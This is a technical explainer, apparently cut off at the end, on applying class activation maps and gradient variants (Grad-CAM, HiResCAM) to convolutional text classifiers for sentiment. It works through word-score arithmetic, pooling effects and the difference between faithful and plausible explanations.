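# Class activation maps for text: finding the words behind a sentiment prediction

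## Sentiment classifiers and class activation maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) shows which parts of an input led a neural network to assign it to a class. The method comes from computer vision, where the parts are regions of a photograph and the result is a heat map over the picture. Researchers later applied it to text, where the parts are words or short runs of words. One use is in sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. This task is part of sentiment analysis, which *Deep Learning for Sentiment Analysis* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2018) describes as the computational study of people's opinions and emotions towards products, organisations, events and many other things.

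Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive, with a probability of 93%, and a developer wants to know which words led to that label. The developer might suspect that it depends on the name of a famous director and not on the reviewer's opinion of the film. To check, the developer needs an attribution, which is a score for each part of the input that is meant to measure how much that part contributed to one prediction.

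### Labels for texts, not for words

A sentiment classifier learns from example texts, each with a single label. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, which introduced a large collection of film reviews, notes that many online documents already carry such a label in the form of a star rating. In a collection of IMDb reviews on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, each review is a text file in a folder for either positive or negative reviews, and the file name gives the stars out of ten. The training and test sets leave out reviews with more neutral ratings. The labels don't mark where in a review the opinion lies. An eight-star review may well contain a paragraph of complaints, and that paragraph counts as positive along with the rest.

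Labels for single words have to be requested from annotators. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) had annotators label each text and also highlight the evidence for the label, called a rationale. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, is a partial exception to the shortage of word labels because it has ratings for phrases as well as for whole sentences. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) used rationales derived from those phrase ratings. These rationales cover on average 46% of the tokens in a sentence (the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that a model reads).

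Even if every dataset had rationales, they would not answer the developer's question, because they record what a person considers evidence. A classifier learns patterns that help it predict the labels, and Kamp and colleagues note that these need not match a human reading of the task. For example, a model for recognising arguments may end up relying on the vocabulary of particular topics. An attribution therefore has to be derived from the model's own computations.

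### The text CNN

The simplest network to work through is Kim's (2014) version of the convolutional network for text, or text CNN, from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*. Convolutional networks came from computer vision, and Kim's version has just one convolutional layer.

The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Kim used lists of 300 numbers, which the program word2vec had learned from 100 billion words of Google News. These numbers reflect how people use a word more than what opinion it expresses, so the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good". When Kim let training on SST adjust the embeddings, the four nearest neighbours of "bad" became "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid".

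Filters then slide over the text. A filter is a learned pattern, in practice a list of weights, that covers $h$ consecutive tokens at a time. At position $i$ the network multiplies the embeddings of those tokens by the filter's weights, number by number, and adds up the products:

$$A_k(i) = f(\mathbf{u}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b_k)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}$ is the $h$ embeddings joined end to end, $\mathbf{u}_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. In Kim's experiments, $f$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with (0.5, 1) for "truly" and (2, 1) for "funny". A two-word filter with weights (1, 0, 1, 1) and constant −0.5 then has the value 0.5 + 0 + 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 3 for "truly funny".

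Repeating this calculation at every position in a text of $N$ tokens gives a row of $N - h + 1$ numbers called the filter's feature map. High values mark the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that match the filter's pattern.

Texts differ in length and so do their feature maps, but the output layer needs a fixed number of inputs. Pooling solves this by reducing each feature map to one number, $F_k$. Kim took the maximum, so each filter contributes only its best match. With 100 filters each for windows of three, four and five tokens, every text becomes 300 numbers.

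The output layer is linear. For each class $c$, it multiplies the pooled number from each filter $k$ by a weight $w_k^c$, then adds up the results and a constant for the class. The total, $S_c$, is the logit, the class's score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. On SST with two classes, this small network reached an accuracy of 87.2%. A variant with two copies of the embeddings, one fixed and one adjustable, reached 88.1%.

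Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, retrained the network under many settings and found no form of pooling that did better than taking the maximum. Average pooling did much worse on the two datasets where they report it, one of customer reviews and one of questions, and it ran so slowly that they did not finish the rest. They averaged over stretches of 3, 10, 20 or 30 positions, not over the whole feature map, so the result is only indirect evidence about the pooling that CAM needs. They suggest that max pooling may do better because a single informative n-gram, wherever it appears in the sentence, can predict the label better than the whole sentence does.

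### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that classify photographs. Training had given these networks a label for each picture and no information about where in the picture the object was, which is much the same position as that of a sentiment classifier with its star ratings. In an image network, the feature map $A_k(x,y)$ records how strongly filter $k$ responds at each point of a coarse grid. The networks that Zhou and colleagues used pool each map by adding it up over the grid and pass the totals straight to a linear output layer:

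$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

A class activation map applies the same weights one step earlier, before the pooling:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y)$$

It is the feature maps added up position by position, each weighted by its filter's weight for the class. Since the logit is a sum over filters of sums over positions, the order of the two sums makes no difference:

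$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

So the map divides the logit exactly among the positions. In an invented example, a grid has four cells and two filters. Filter 1 has the values 3, 0, 1, 0 and the weight 2 for the class "dome"; filter 2 has the values 0, 2, 0, 0 and the weight −1. Pooling first gives totals of 4 and 2 and a logit of 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6. The map has the values 6, −2, 2, 0, which also add up to 6, and the negative value means that the second cell counts against "dome".

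Two details in the paper affect whether the map adds up to the logit. Zhou and colleagues call their pooling an average but write it as a plain sum. With a true average, the map adds up to the logit times the number of positions, which changes only the scale. They also set the output layer's constant to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. If a network keeps the constant, that part of the logit doesn't belong to any position.

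The maps depend on the class. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the maps could locate objects in the ImageNet challenge, an object recognition competition, by drawing a box around the strongest region. With five guesses allowed per image, their best system failed to name and locate the object in 37.1% of cases. AlexNet, an earlier network that, unlike theirs, was trained with boxes, failed in 34.2%.

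To produce class activation maps, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers of existing networks, add pooling and a single linear layer, and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. They also tried maximum pooling instead of average pooling. Classification was about as accurate, but the localization error on the validation images rose from 43.0% to 45.3%. They argue that average pooling rewards a network for responding to every informative part of an object, while maximum pooling rewards only its response to the most informative part. This is awkward for text because Kim's network uses maximum pooling.

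### Grad-CAM

CAM needs feature maps that reach the output layer through average pooling and nothing else. Many networks have further layers in between, and then no single weight connects a filter to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient of the logit with respect to $A_k(x,y)$ is the rate at which the logit changes when that one value rises slightly, and the procedure that trains neural networks computes such rates anyway. Grad-CAM averages them over all $Z$ positions of a feature map to get the filter's weight, forms the weighted sum and cuts negative values to zero:

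$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Grad-CAM doesn't require rebuilding or retraining the network. Selvaraju and colleagues report that rebuilding VGG-16, a standard image classifier, for CAM raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM on the original network and CAM on the rebuilt one were about equally good at localization, with Grad-CAM slightly better when allowed one guess per image and CAM slightly better when allowed five.

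Where CAM applies, the two methods agree on the weights. In the four-cell example, raising any value of filter 1 by a small amount raises the logit by twice that amount, so the gradient is 2 everywhere and its average is 2, the weight that CAM uses. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues prove this in general in the December 2019 version of *Grad-CAM*, up to a constant factor of $1/Z$. This factor comes from true average pooling, and rescaling the map for display removes it.

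The cut at zero is a real difference, though, because it turns the example's map from 6, −2, 2, 0 into 6, 0, 2, 0, which adds up to 8 while the logit is still 6. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that support the class, reasoning that negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture, and they found that localization got worse without the cut. In a film review with two possible labels, the negative values are harder to dismiss. They mark the words that count against the predicted class, and a reader may well want to see "dull" marked in a review labelled positive.

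In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on CAM-style methods and express the methods in one common form, a weighted sum of feature maps, usually with negative values set to zero. Most of the methods differ in where the weights come from, which layer supplies the feature maps and how the result is evaluated. They also note a weakness in every gradient-based version. A gradient measures how the score responds to a small change in a feature, which is not necessarily how much the feature contributed, so it can be close to zero even for a feature that matters a great deal.

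### From pictures to sentences

All 57 of those papers concern vision. A sentence can also be represented as a grid of numbers, with each token's embedding as a row. Zhang and Wallace, following earlier work, treat this grid as an "image" and run filters over it. The comparison works for the arithmetic, but the grid's two axes have little in common with the height and width of a photograph.

The rows follow the order of the words, but the order of the columns is arbitrary. Shuffling the columns and the filters' weights in the same way would not change the network's output. Unlike neighbouring pixels, which usually show the same thing, neighbouring numbers in an embedding need not be related. Each column stands for some latent feature of words, not a place, so it makes no sense to ask where in the embedding the evidence lies. A text filter therefore spans the whole embedding and moves only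 along the sequence of words. Its feature map is a single row, so a heat map for text has one score per position.

Each position on that line corresponds to an n-gram rather than a single word, and neighbouring n-grams share most of their words. For a sentence of 20 tokens, Kim's filters give feature maps of 18, 17 and 16 positions, depending on whether they span three, four or five tokens, so even adding the maps together requires deciding how to align them. Image networks have a milder form of this problem. Their grids are coarse (14 by 14 cells for VGG-16), but stretching the map over the picture and letting the colours blur is good enough. A blurred map over a sentence is less useful for identifying which words mattered.

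An English reader knows that a highlighted "wonderful" is positive before hearing anything about the model, whereas a patch of pixels means little until the viewer sees that it is part of a toothbrush. The network represents words and punctuation marks alike as lists of numbers that training has adjusted to the task, and Kim found that his network had learned to associate exclamation marks with effusive expressions. But to a reader, a heat map that highlights "wonderful" will look right and one that highlights an exclamation mark will look odd, whichever of the two the prediction depended on.

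### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for this problem are plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two, and they illustrate the harm with an imaginary system that produces heat maps. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with these maps than without them, because the type of token highlighted would show whether the model was right. Yet the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility so that an explanation can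 be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct.

Conversely, a faithful map can reveal a shortcut that people do not want, as Eshghi and colleagues remark. If the developer was right about the famous director, a faithful map of the review will highlight the director's name, which will look like a bad explanation to most people.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether a heat map looks right cannot test faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the map. They also rule out human labels, which bring in what the model should have done. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, accordingly measures plausibility as overlap with the words that annotators highlighted and, separately, faithfulness as whether the highlighted words influence the prediction.

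Influence is itself only a proxy for what the model computed. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in a short paper also titled *Grad-CAM*, covered patches of photographs, measured how much the class score changed, and compared the results with the heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.261 for a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 0.168 for an older gradient method. Even the higher figure is far from 1, and it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the heat map and how much from covering parts of the image. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, the available tests rest on different assumptions, their results can vary with the task and the model, and validating faithfulness is still an open problem.

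Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, because any explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task. They suggest that a method might fail on question answering and still be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews.

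## Word scores from average-pooled networks

Carrying CAM over from pictures to text takes only a small change to the formula. With one row of positions instead of a grid, the score at position $i$ for class $c$ is

$$M_c(i) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(i)$$

where $A_k$ is the feature map of filter $k$ and $w_k^c$ is that filter's weight for the class. If the filters cover one word at a time, each position is a word and $M_c$ is a list of word scores. Yuan, Wu and Xiang (2017), in *Task-specific Word Identification from Short Texts Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, built a classifier of this kind. They call the list a score vector and don't use the name CAM, but they describe their approach as similar in principle to locating objects in images.

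### One-word filters

Yuan and colleagues wanted to find the words in a short text that go with its label. Researchers already had dictionaries of positive and negative words for sentiment, but for many other tasks, such as recognising discriminatory tweets, they had only labelled texts. Yuan and colleagues used a text CNN with 100 filters, each one word wide, and trained one version with average pooling and another with max pooling. They then applied the formula above and picked out the highest-scoring words.

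Suppose a network has one filter that responds to praise and another that responds to complaints, with weights of +1 and −1 for the positive class, and it processes the text "slow start wonderful end".

| | slow | start | wonderful | end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise filter | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Complaint filter | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Word score | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network computes the logit from the two pooled values, 1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The word scores have the same average, 0.5. This is no accident of the numbers. With average pooling over $N$ positions and a constant $b_c$ in the output layer,

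$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_k(i) = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i M_c(i)$$

Zhou and colleagues gave the same proof for images, except that they used a sum instead of an average and left out the constant.

Because the scores are divided by the number of words, $N$, the same score adds less to the logit in a longer text. "Wonderful" has a score of 4 and adds 4/4 = 1 to the logit here. In a forty-word review it would still have a score of 4, but it would add only 4/40 = 0.1.

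Word scores for a single class can also mislead, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. A word that raises both logits equally has no effect on the prediction. Suppose the filters' weights for the negative class are −0.5 and +1. The word scores for that class are then 2, 0, −2, 0, which average 0, and the network gives the positive label a probability of about 62%. To see which words moved this probability away from 50%, one has to subtract the negative scores from the positive ones, which gives −4, 0, 6, 0. A word that scored 3 for both classes would look important in each list, but its difference would be 0. Yuan and colleagues used the scores for one class at a time.

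### What the exact sum covers

The equation divides the logit among the positions of the last convolutional layer. It doesn't explain how the values in that layer came about.

With one-word filters there is little left to explain, because the value at each position depends on that word's embedding and nothing else. If an editor replaced "wonderful" with a word to which neither filter responds, the logit would fall from 0.5 to −0.5, a drop of exactly 4/4. (Deleting the word, which is how researchers often test such scores, would lower it slightly more, since the average would then run over three words.)

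The disadvantage is that such a network cannot use word order, so "good" has the same score in "not good" as in "very good". In effect, training builds a dictionary from the labels, with one fixed score per word and class. On SST, this network reached 81.23% accuracy with average pooling and 82.33% with max pooling. Kim's network, with filters of three to five words, had reached 87.2%, although the set-ups differed.

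Wider filters can tell "not good" from "very good", but the sum then gives exact scores only for spans of words. Suppose the praise filter spans two words and has the value 4 at "wonderful end". "Wonderful" may have supplied all of it, or "end" may have supplied half, and the map would look the same. In a network with several convolutional layers, each value in the last layer depends on a longer stretch of text, and the sum doesn't show how the words in that stretch combined. With max pooling, the logit is no longer a sum over all positions, because only the highest value in each feature map reaches it.

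### Agreement with sentiment lexicons

Yuan and colleagues tested their word scores on sentiment because they had sentiment dictionaries to compare them with. They merged two of these into a list of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words. Then they checked how often the highest-scored word in a text was on the list, using two sets of short film-review texts, SST and MR.

The word scores were compared with three other ways of choosing words. The first, TF-IDF, favours words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. The second scored words by the weights of a linear classifier trained on TF-IDF values. The third, gradient saliency, used the same convolutional networks as the word scores, but ranked each word by the size of the gradient of the class score with respect to the word's embedding.

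| How the top word was chosen | MR | SST |
|---|---|---|
| Word scores, average pooling | 66.80% | 71.24% |
| Word scores, max pooling | 61.01% | 68.35% |
| TF-IDF with a linear classifier | 43.93% | 50.67% |
| Gradient saliency, max pooling | 29.55% or 16.75% | 35.67% or 20.00% |
| TF-IDF alone | 22.78% | 25.14% |
| Gradient saliency, average pooling | 17.52% | 17.83% |

Max-pooled saliency has two figures because the paper's tables disagree. One table gives accuracy and the other precision, but the two should be nearly equal when a method picks a single word per text, and for most of the methods they are. For max-pooled saliency on MR, the tables give 29.55% and 16.75%. TF-IDF alone has a similar discrepancy (22.78% and 30.48%). By either figure, both methods are far behind the word scores.

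Yuan and colleagues don't report how often a random guess would succeed, but this can be estimated from their other results. On MR, 66.93% of the top words from the average-pooled network were on the list (the precision), and they made up 33.79% of all the listed words in the texts. An average MR text therefore contains about two listed words out of about 20, so a random pick would be on the list about 10% of the time. The small number of listed words also explains why the results look worse when the method picks more words. With five words per text, only 30.43% were on the list, but the maximum possible was about 40%, and the five words included three quarters of the listed words.

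Average pooling did better than max pooling on this test but slightly worse at classifying the texts. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to max pooling preserving the most telling feature at full strength, which helps classification, while average pooling keeps something from every word, which helps on this test. Zhou and colleagues made much the same argument for photographs.

Gradient saliency performed poorly on the same network, so the difference comes from the methods. If the filters use ReLU and the praise filter responds to "wonderful" with 4 and to "fine" with 0.1, it contributes equally to the gradient at both words, because the slope of ReLU is 1 wherever its output is positive. Only the word score distinguishes the two words. This is an example of the weakness that Eshghi and colleagues noted in gradient-based maps.

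### Why a lexicon measures plausibility

People compiled the lexicons without knowledge of the network, so agreement with a lexicon measures how plausible the word scores are to people. A program that ignored the network and looked up each word in the lexicon would get a perfect result on every text that contained a listed word, but it would not help a developer who suspects that the classifier depends on a director's name.

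Faithful scores, on the other hand, do worse on the lexicon test whenever a network uses something that isn't in the lexicon. *Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002) gives "How could anyone sit through this movie?" as an example of a sentence with no obviously negative word. A classifier could well learn to label it correctly, perhaps from "sit through" or the question mark, and the lexicon test would then count scores that correctly identified those cues as wrong.

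Pang and colleagues also found that people are not especially good at guessing which words are useful. They asked two computer science students to list words that would indicate good and bad film reviews, then classified 1,400 reviews by counting the listed words. The students' lists, which included "dazzling", "gripping", "awful" and "boring", gave accuracies of 58% and 64%, compared with 50% by chance. A third list of similar length, based partly on word counts from the reviews, reached 69%. It included "still", "!" and "?", which tends to occur in sentences like "What was the director thinking?"

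Classifiers trained on thousands of words did better still. All three types that Pang and colleagues tested were more accurate with the 2,633 most frequent words of any kind (80.3% to 81.4%) than with 2,633 adjectives (75.1% to 77.7%), although one might expect adjectives to carry most of the opinion. They had not removed common words such as "the".

A further experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows that a high score on such a test can mean little. They collected tweets with hashtags about sexism or racism, and two experts marked the relevant words in 300 of them. With average pooling, the top-scored word was one of the marked words 99.65% of the time. But the hashtags had also supplied the labels, and the researchers deleted only the hash signs, leaving the words "sexism" and "racism" in the text. The method ranked these words highly most often. The scores may well accurately reflect a classifier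 that relies on the label words left in the tweets.

For some tasks, people have no expectations to compare the word scores with. Yuan and colleagues also trained a max-pooled network to tell genuine hotel reviews from paid fakes, all of them favourable. The words it associated most with genuine reviews included "floor", "bathroom", "large" and "small", while the fakes had more words like "amazing" and "luxury". This makes sense in hindsight, because someone who has stayed in a hotel can describe the bathroom, but people would be unlikely to list "floor" as a sign of honesty in advance.

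### CAM² and longer phrases

*Sentiment Classification with Word Attention based on Weakly Supervised Learning* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) applied CAM to a network much closer to Kim's. The model, CAM², has 128 filters for each width of three, four and five words, and uses average pooling instead of max pooling.

With a three-word filter, the first word of a review would ordinarily fall into only one window, while a word in the middle would fall into three. Lee and colleagues therefore add $h-1$ blanks (rows of zeros) before the first word and after the last, where $h$ is the filter's width, so that every word falls into exactly $h$ windows.

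The model computes a map for each filter width by weighting the feature maps as usual. Each entry in the map belongs to a window, so a word's score is the average over the $h$ windows that contain it:

$$s_c(p) = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{q=p}^{p+h-1} M_c(q)$$

The final score is the sum of these averages for the three widths. Averaging is one of several possible ways to share a window's score among its words, and its effect is visible in the scores Lee and colleagues report for "this film is actually quite entertaining", which the network classified as positive: 0.0145, 0.0291, 0.1324, 0.2183, 0.2561 and 0.3496. The scores add up to 1, so they appear to be shares of a total. They also rise smoothly towards the last word, as one would expect if "entertaining" produced most of the score and its neighbours received some of it through shared windows.

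Because of the padding, the word scores no longer add up exactly to the logit, even after allowing for text length and the constant. The first three-word window contains two blanks and one word, so only a third of its score reaches a word. Lee and colleagues also cut longer reviews to 100 words and padded shorter ones to that length with more blanks. In a short review, many windows contain only blanks, and these still count towards the network's average.

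### When the top word is "the"

Lee and colleagues trained CAM² on English reviews from IMDB and Korean reviews from WATCHA, a film recommendation service, and compared five ways of supplying the embeddings. One version started with random embeddings and adjusted them during training. The static version used word2vec embeddings learned from the same reviews and kept them fixed. A third started with the word2vec embeddings and adjusted them during training, and the other two combined several sets of embeddings.

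The random version reached 84.35% accuracy on IMDB, second only to the largest combination at 87.29%. On WATCHA it was the best of the five, at 77.93%. The static version was the worst on both datasets, with 77.50% on IMDB and 71.50% on WATCHA.

To see which words the models relied on, Lee and colleagues took the five highest-scored words from each test review and counted which appeared most often. For the random version on IMDB, the list for positive reviews begins with "the", "and", "a", "of" and "is", and the list for negative reviews begins almost the same way. Neither list contains any obvious opinion words. The static version's lists include "great", "excellent" and "wonderful" for positive reviews and "bad", "awful" and "boring" for negative ones.

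Lee and colleagues conclude that updating the embeddings helps classification, but that for highlighting words, preserving the general relations between words is more important. The comparison between the random and static versions fits that conclusion. The third version fits it less well, because it updated its embeddings and was more accurate than the static one (82.57%), yet has about as many opinion words in its lists. The random version may differ simply because it lacked word2vec's information about which words people use alike. When "superb" and "excellent" start out with similar embeddings, a filter that learns to respond to one will tend to respond to the other. When the embeddings start out random, the network has to learn about each word separately, and it sees a rare word far less often than "the", which occurs in nearly every review.

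A map that highlights "the" may look wrong to a reader but still correctly show which words the random version used. Only the labels shape this version's embeddings during training, so the embedding for "the" need not stay neutral. The filters span three to five words, so "the" can also matter in combination, as in "the worst" or "the best".

The lists don't prove that the network used "the". They count how often each word reaches the top five, so a word that appears many times in each review has many chances to be counted, while "superb" can be the top word every time it appears and still rank low. "The" may also get its score from a neighbour, since some windows in "the best film" contain both words and "the" shares the score of "best". And Lee and colleagues score each review only for its predicted class, so part of a word's score may raise both logits equally and cancel out. Testing whether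 the network used "the" would require changing the word and checking whether the prediction changed.

The most frequent word in all ten Korean lists is the word for "film". Lee and colleagues also split the text at spaces, which is a problem in Korean because the language attaches endings to its words. A word they translate as "none" therefore appears in three forms, each counted separately.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the highlighted words only by inspection, because they found it difficult to measure how appropriate the words were. Some of their examples are still informative. One IMDB reviewer gave a film nine stars out of ten, calling the plot "very interesting and touching" and the acting mediocre. Three versions of the model classified the review as positive and two as negative. For each version, Lee and colleagues marked the 10% of words with the highest scores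 in one colour and the 10% with the lowest in another, so a reader can see both the evidence and the counter-evidence. The counter-evidence is visible because they kept the negative values, which Grad-CAM sets to zero.

Checking highlighted words against those that people selected in the same text is more precise than checking them against a lexicon, because the selections take context into account. Lim, Sa and colleagues (2021), in *Subsentence extraction from text using coverage-based deep learning language models*, worked with 27,480 tweets in which annotators had selected the part that conveys the sentiment. They applied CAM to a classifier for these tweets but showed the highlights only as examples and did not measure their overlap with the annotators' selections. That overlap would still measure plausibility, and the selections are not entirely reliable. Lim and colleagues found 1,112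 positive and negative tweets in which stray spaces had shifted the selection. In one negative tweet, for example, the selected text was "onna", from "gonna miss every one".

### Signed scores beyond sentiment

The method can also be used for tasks other than sentiment prediction. Guélorget, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news*, applied it to a classifier that labels news articles as biased or legitimate. They chose CAM partly because the sign of a word's score shows which class the word favours. Attention scores, which some other networks produce, range from 0 to 1 and show only how important a word is.

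Their network has three convolutional layers, each with 128 filters five tokens wide, followed by average pooling. Padding keeps the number of positions equal to the number of tokens, so every token gets a score directly. The researchers averaged each word's scores over all its occurrences. Unlike Lee and colleagues' counts, these averages don't favor common words. However, they weight scores from short and long articles equally, even though the same score moves the logit less in a long article.

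Among adjectives and adverbs that occurred at least ten times, "disgusting", "Orwellian" and "idiotic" had some of the highest scores for biased articles. Guélorget and colleagues compared the results with a lexicon of vague and subjective words that some of the team had compiled, and found only nine of the thirty highest-scoring words in it. The test that Yuan and colleagues used would have counted the other 21 as errors. Guélorget and colleagues treated them as candidates for the lexicon, except for two that the software had wrongly tagged as adjectives.

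The words that counted most strongly towards "legitimate" were "Carly" and "Emily", followed closely by "Experian" and "vSphere". The software had mistaken the first two for an adjective and an adverb. These names suggest that the classifier learned partly from the topics and people its sources covered. Guélorget and colleagues mention the risk that a fake-news classifier will focus too much on a few words from its training data, and they see the word scores as a way to investigate it.

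"Sociable" has the highest average, 80.42, from just 32 occurrences. It is an odd word to top a list of signs of bias. With three layers of five-token filters, the value at each position can depend on up to six tokens on either side, so the high score may come from phrases that happened to surround the word.

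## Max pooling and the gradient-based version

Kim's text CNN and most of its successors keep only the maximum of each feature map, and many have hidden layers between the pooled values and the output. Both choices cause problems for CAM.

Let $i_k$ be the position where filter $k$ has its highest value. With max pooling and a linear output layer, the logit is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c A_k(i_k)$$

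This still divides the logit exactly, but only among the positions where a feature map reaches its maximum. Changing any other value doesn't affect the logit, as long as that value stays below the maximum. Yuan and colleagues applied the CAM formula to every position of their max-pooled network anyway, so some of their scores belong to words whose values never reached the output layer.

With a hidden layer between pooling and the output, the CAM formula has no weights to use, so Grad-CAM takes them from gradients. But it averages those gradients over all positions, so with max pooling it also gives scores to words that pooling did not select.

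### Averaging the gradients

Suppose a network has a single one-word filter with a weight of 1 for the positive class and no constant. For the text "good start wonderful end", the filter's values are 3, 0, 4, 0. The logit is 7/4 = 1.75 with average pooling and 4 with max pooling.

With average pooling over $N$ positions, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM up to scale, because the gradient is the same everywhere:

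$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)} = \frac{w_k^c}{N} \quad \text{for every } i$$

Before the cut at zero, the Grad-CAM map is therefore

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{N} A_k(i) = \frac{1}{N} M_c(i)$$

In the example it gives 0.75, 0, 1, 0, which adds up to the logit of 1.75.

With max pooling, only the winning position has any influence:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)} = \begin{cases} w_k^c & \text{if } i = i_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

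The gradients in the example are 0, 0, 1, 0, which correctly identify "wonderful". Grad-CAM then averages them to 1/4 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average. The result is again 0.75, 0, 1, 0, so "good" gets three quarters of the score of "wonderful" even though its value never reached the output layer.

This happens with any text and any filter. The average of one $w_k^c$ and $N-1$ zeros is $w_k^c/N$, which is the same weight that Grad-CAM computes under average pooling. So if the two networks have the same feature maps and output weights, Grad-CAM produces the same map for both, and that map is correct only for the network with average pooling.

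Selvaraju and colleagues also tried using the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average. This made little difference to the localization error on photographs (59.96%, compared with 59.65% for the average). Using the largest gradient would not help here either, because it would multiply both scores by four and leave their ratio at 3 to 4.

### Multiplying position by position

The remedy that Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose is to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each value in a feature map by the gradient at the same position, and only then adds up over the filters:

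$$H_c(i) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}\, A_k(i)$$

| | Average pooling (logit 1.75) | Max pooling (logit 4) |
|---|---|---|
| CAM formula | 3, 0, 4, 0 | 3, 0, 4, 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75, 0, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0, 1, 0 |
| HiResCAM | 0.75, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 0 |

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM reproduces the logit's calculation in any network where the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. The same is true of max pooling followed by a linear output. With the max-pooling gradient, the formula gives $w_k^c A_k(i_k)$ for each filter, and these terms add up to the logit minus its constant term.

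It is not enough for the scores to add up to the logit. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives the formulas for several CAM variants, including XGrad-CAM, which weights each filter by the average of gradient times value divided by the average value. In the max-pooled example the weight is 1 ÷ 1.75 = 4/7, and the scores are about 1.71 for "good" and 2.29 for "wonderful". They add up to the logit, 4, but their ratio is still 3 to 4, which no method that multiplies a whole feature map by one number can change.

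*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) demonstrates the problem in a realistic network. The researchers trained an image classifier with a blind spot. They kept all the weights from the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the final feature maps fixed at zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the photograph, could not affect the output. The classifier still had the right label among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, but Grad-CAM gave positive scores to parts of the blind spot.

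Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove, for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, that the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the picture contains some activity, including the part that has no effect on the network's output. They attribute the error to the use of a single weight per feature map and say that only HiResCAM, among the variants they examined, avoids it. Max pooling similarly discards positions below the maximum, but the discarded positions differ for each filter and each text.

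The faulty Grad-CAM maps can look better than the correct ones. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps for the same picture and class, one from each method. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the object. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better, on average, with the objects' outlines on both networks tested (29.4% against 28.9%, and 31.8% against 29.1%). A reader might similarly prefer a map of "good start wonderful end" that highlights both positive words, even though the max-pooled network used only one.

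### Heat maps of legal sentences

If the network averages each feature map over the whole text, Grad-CAM agrees with HiResCAM, even with hidden layers after the pooling. The gradient is the same at every position, $1/N$ times the gradient with respect to the pooled value $F_k$, so averaging the gradients loses nothing.

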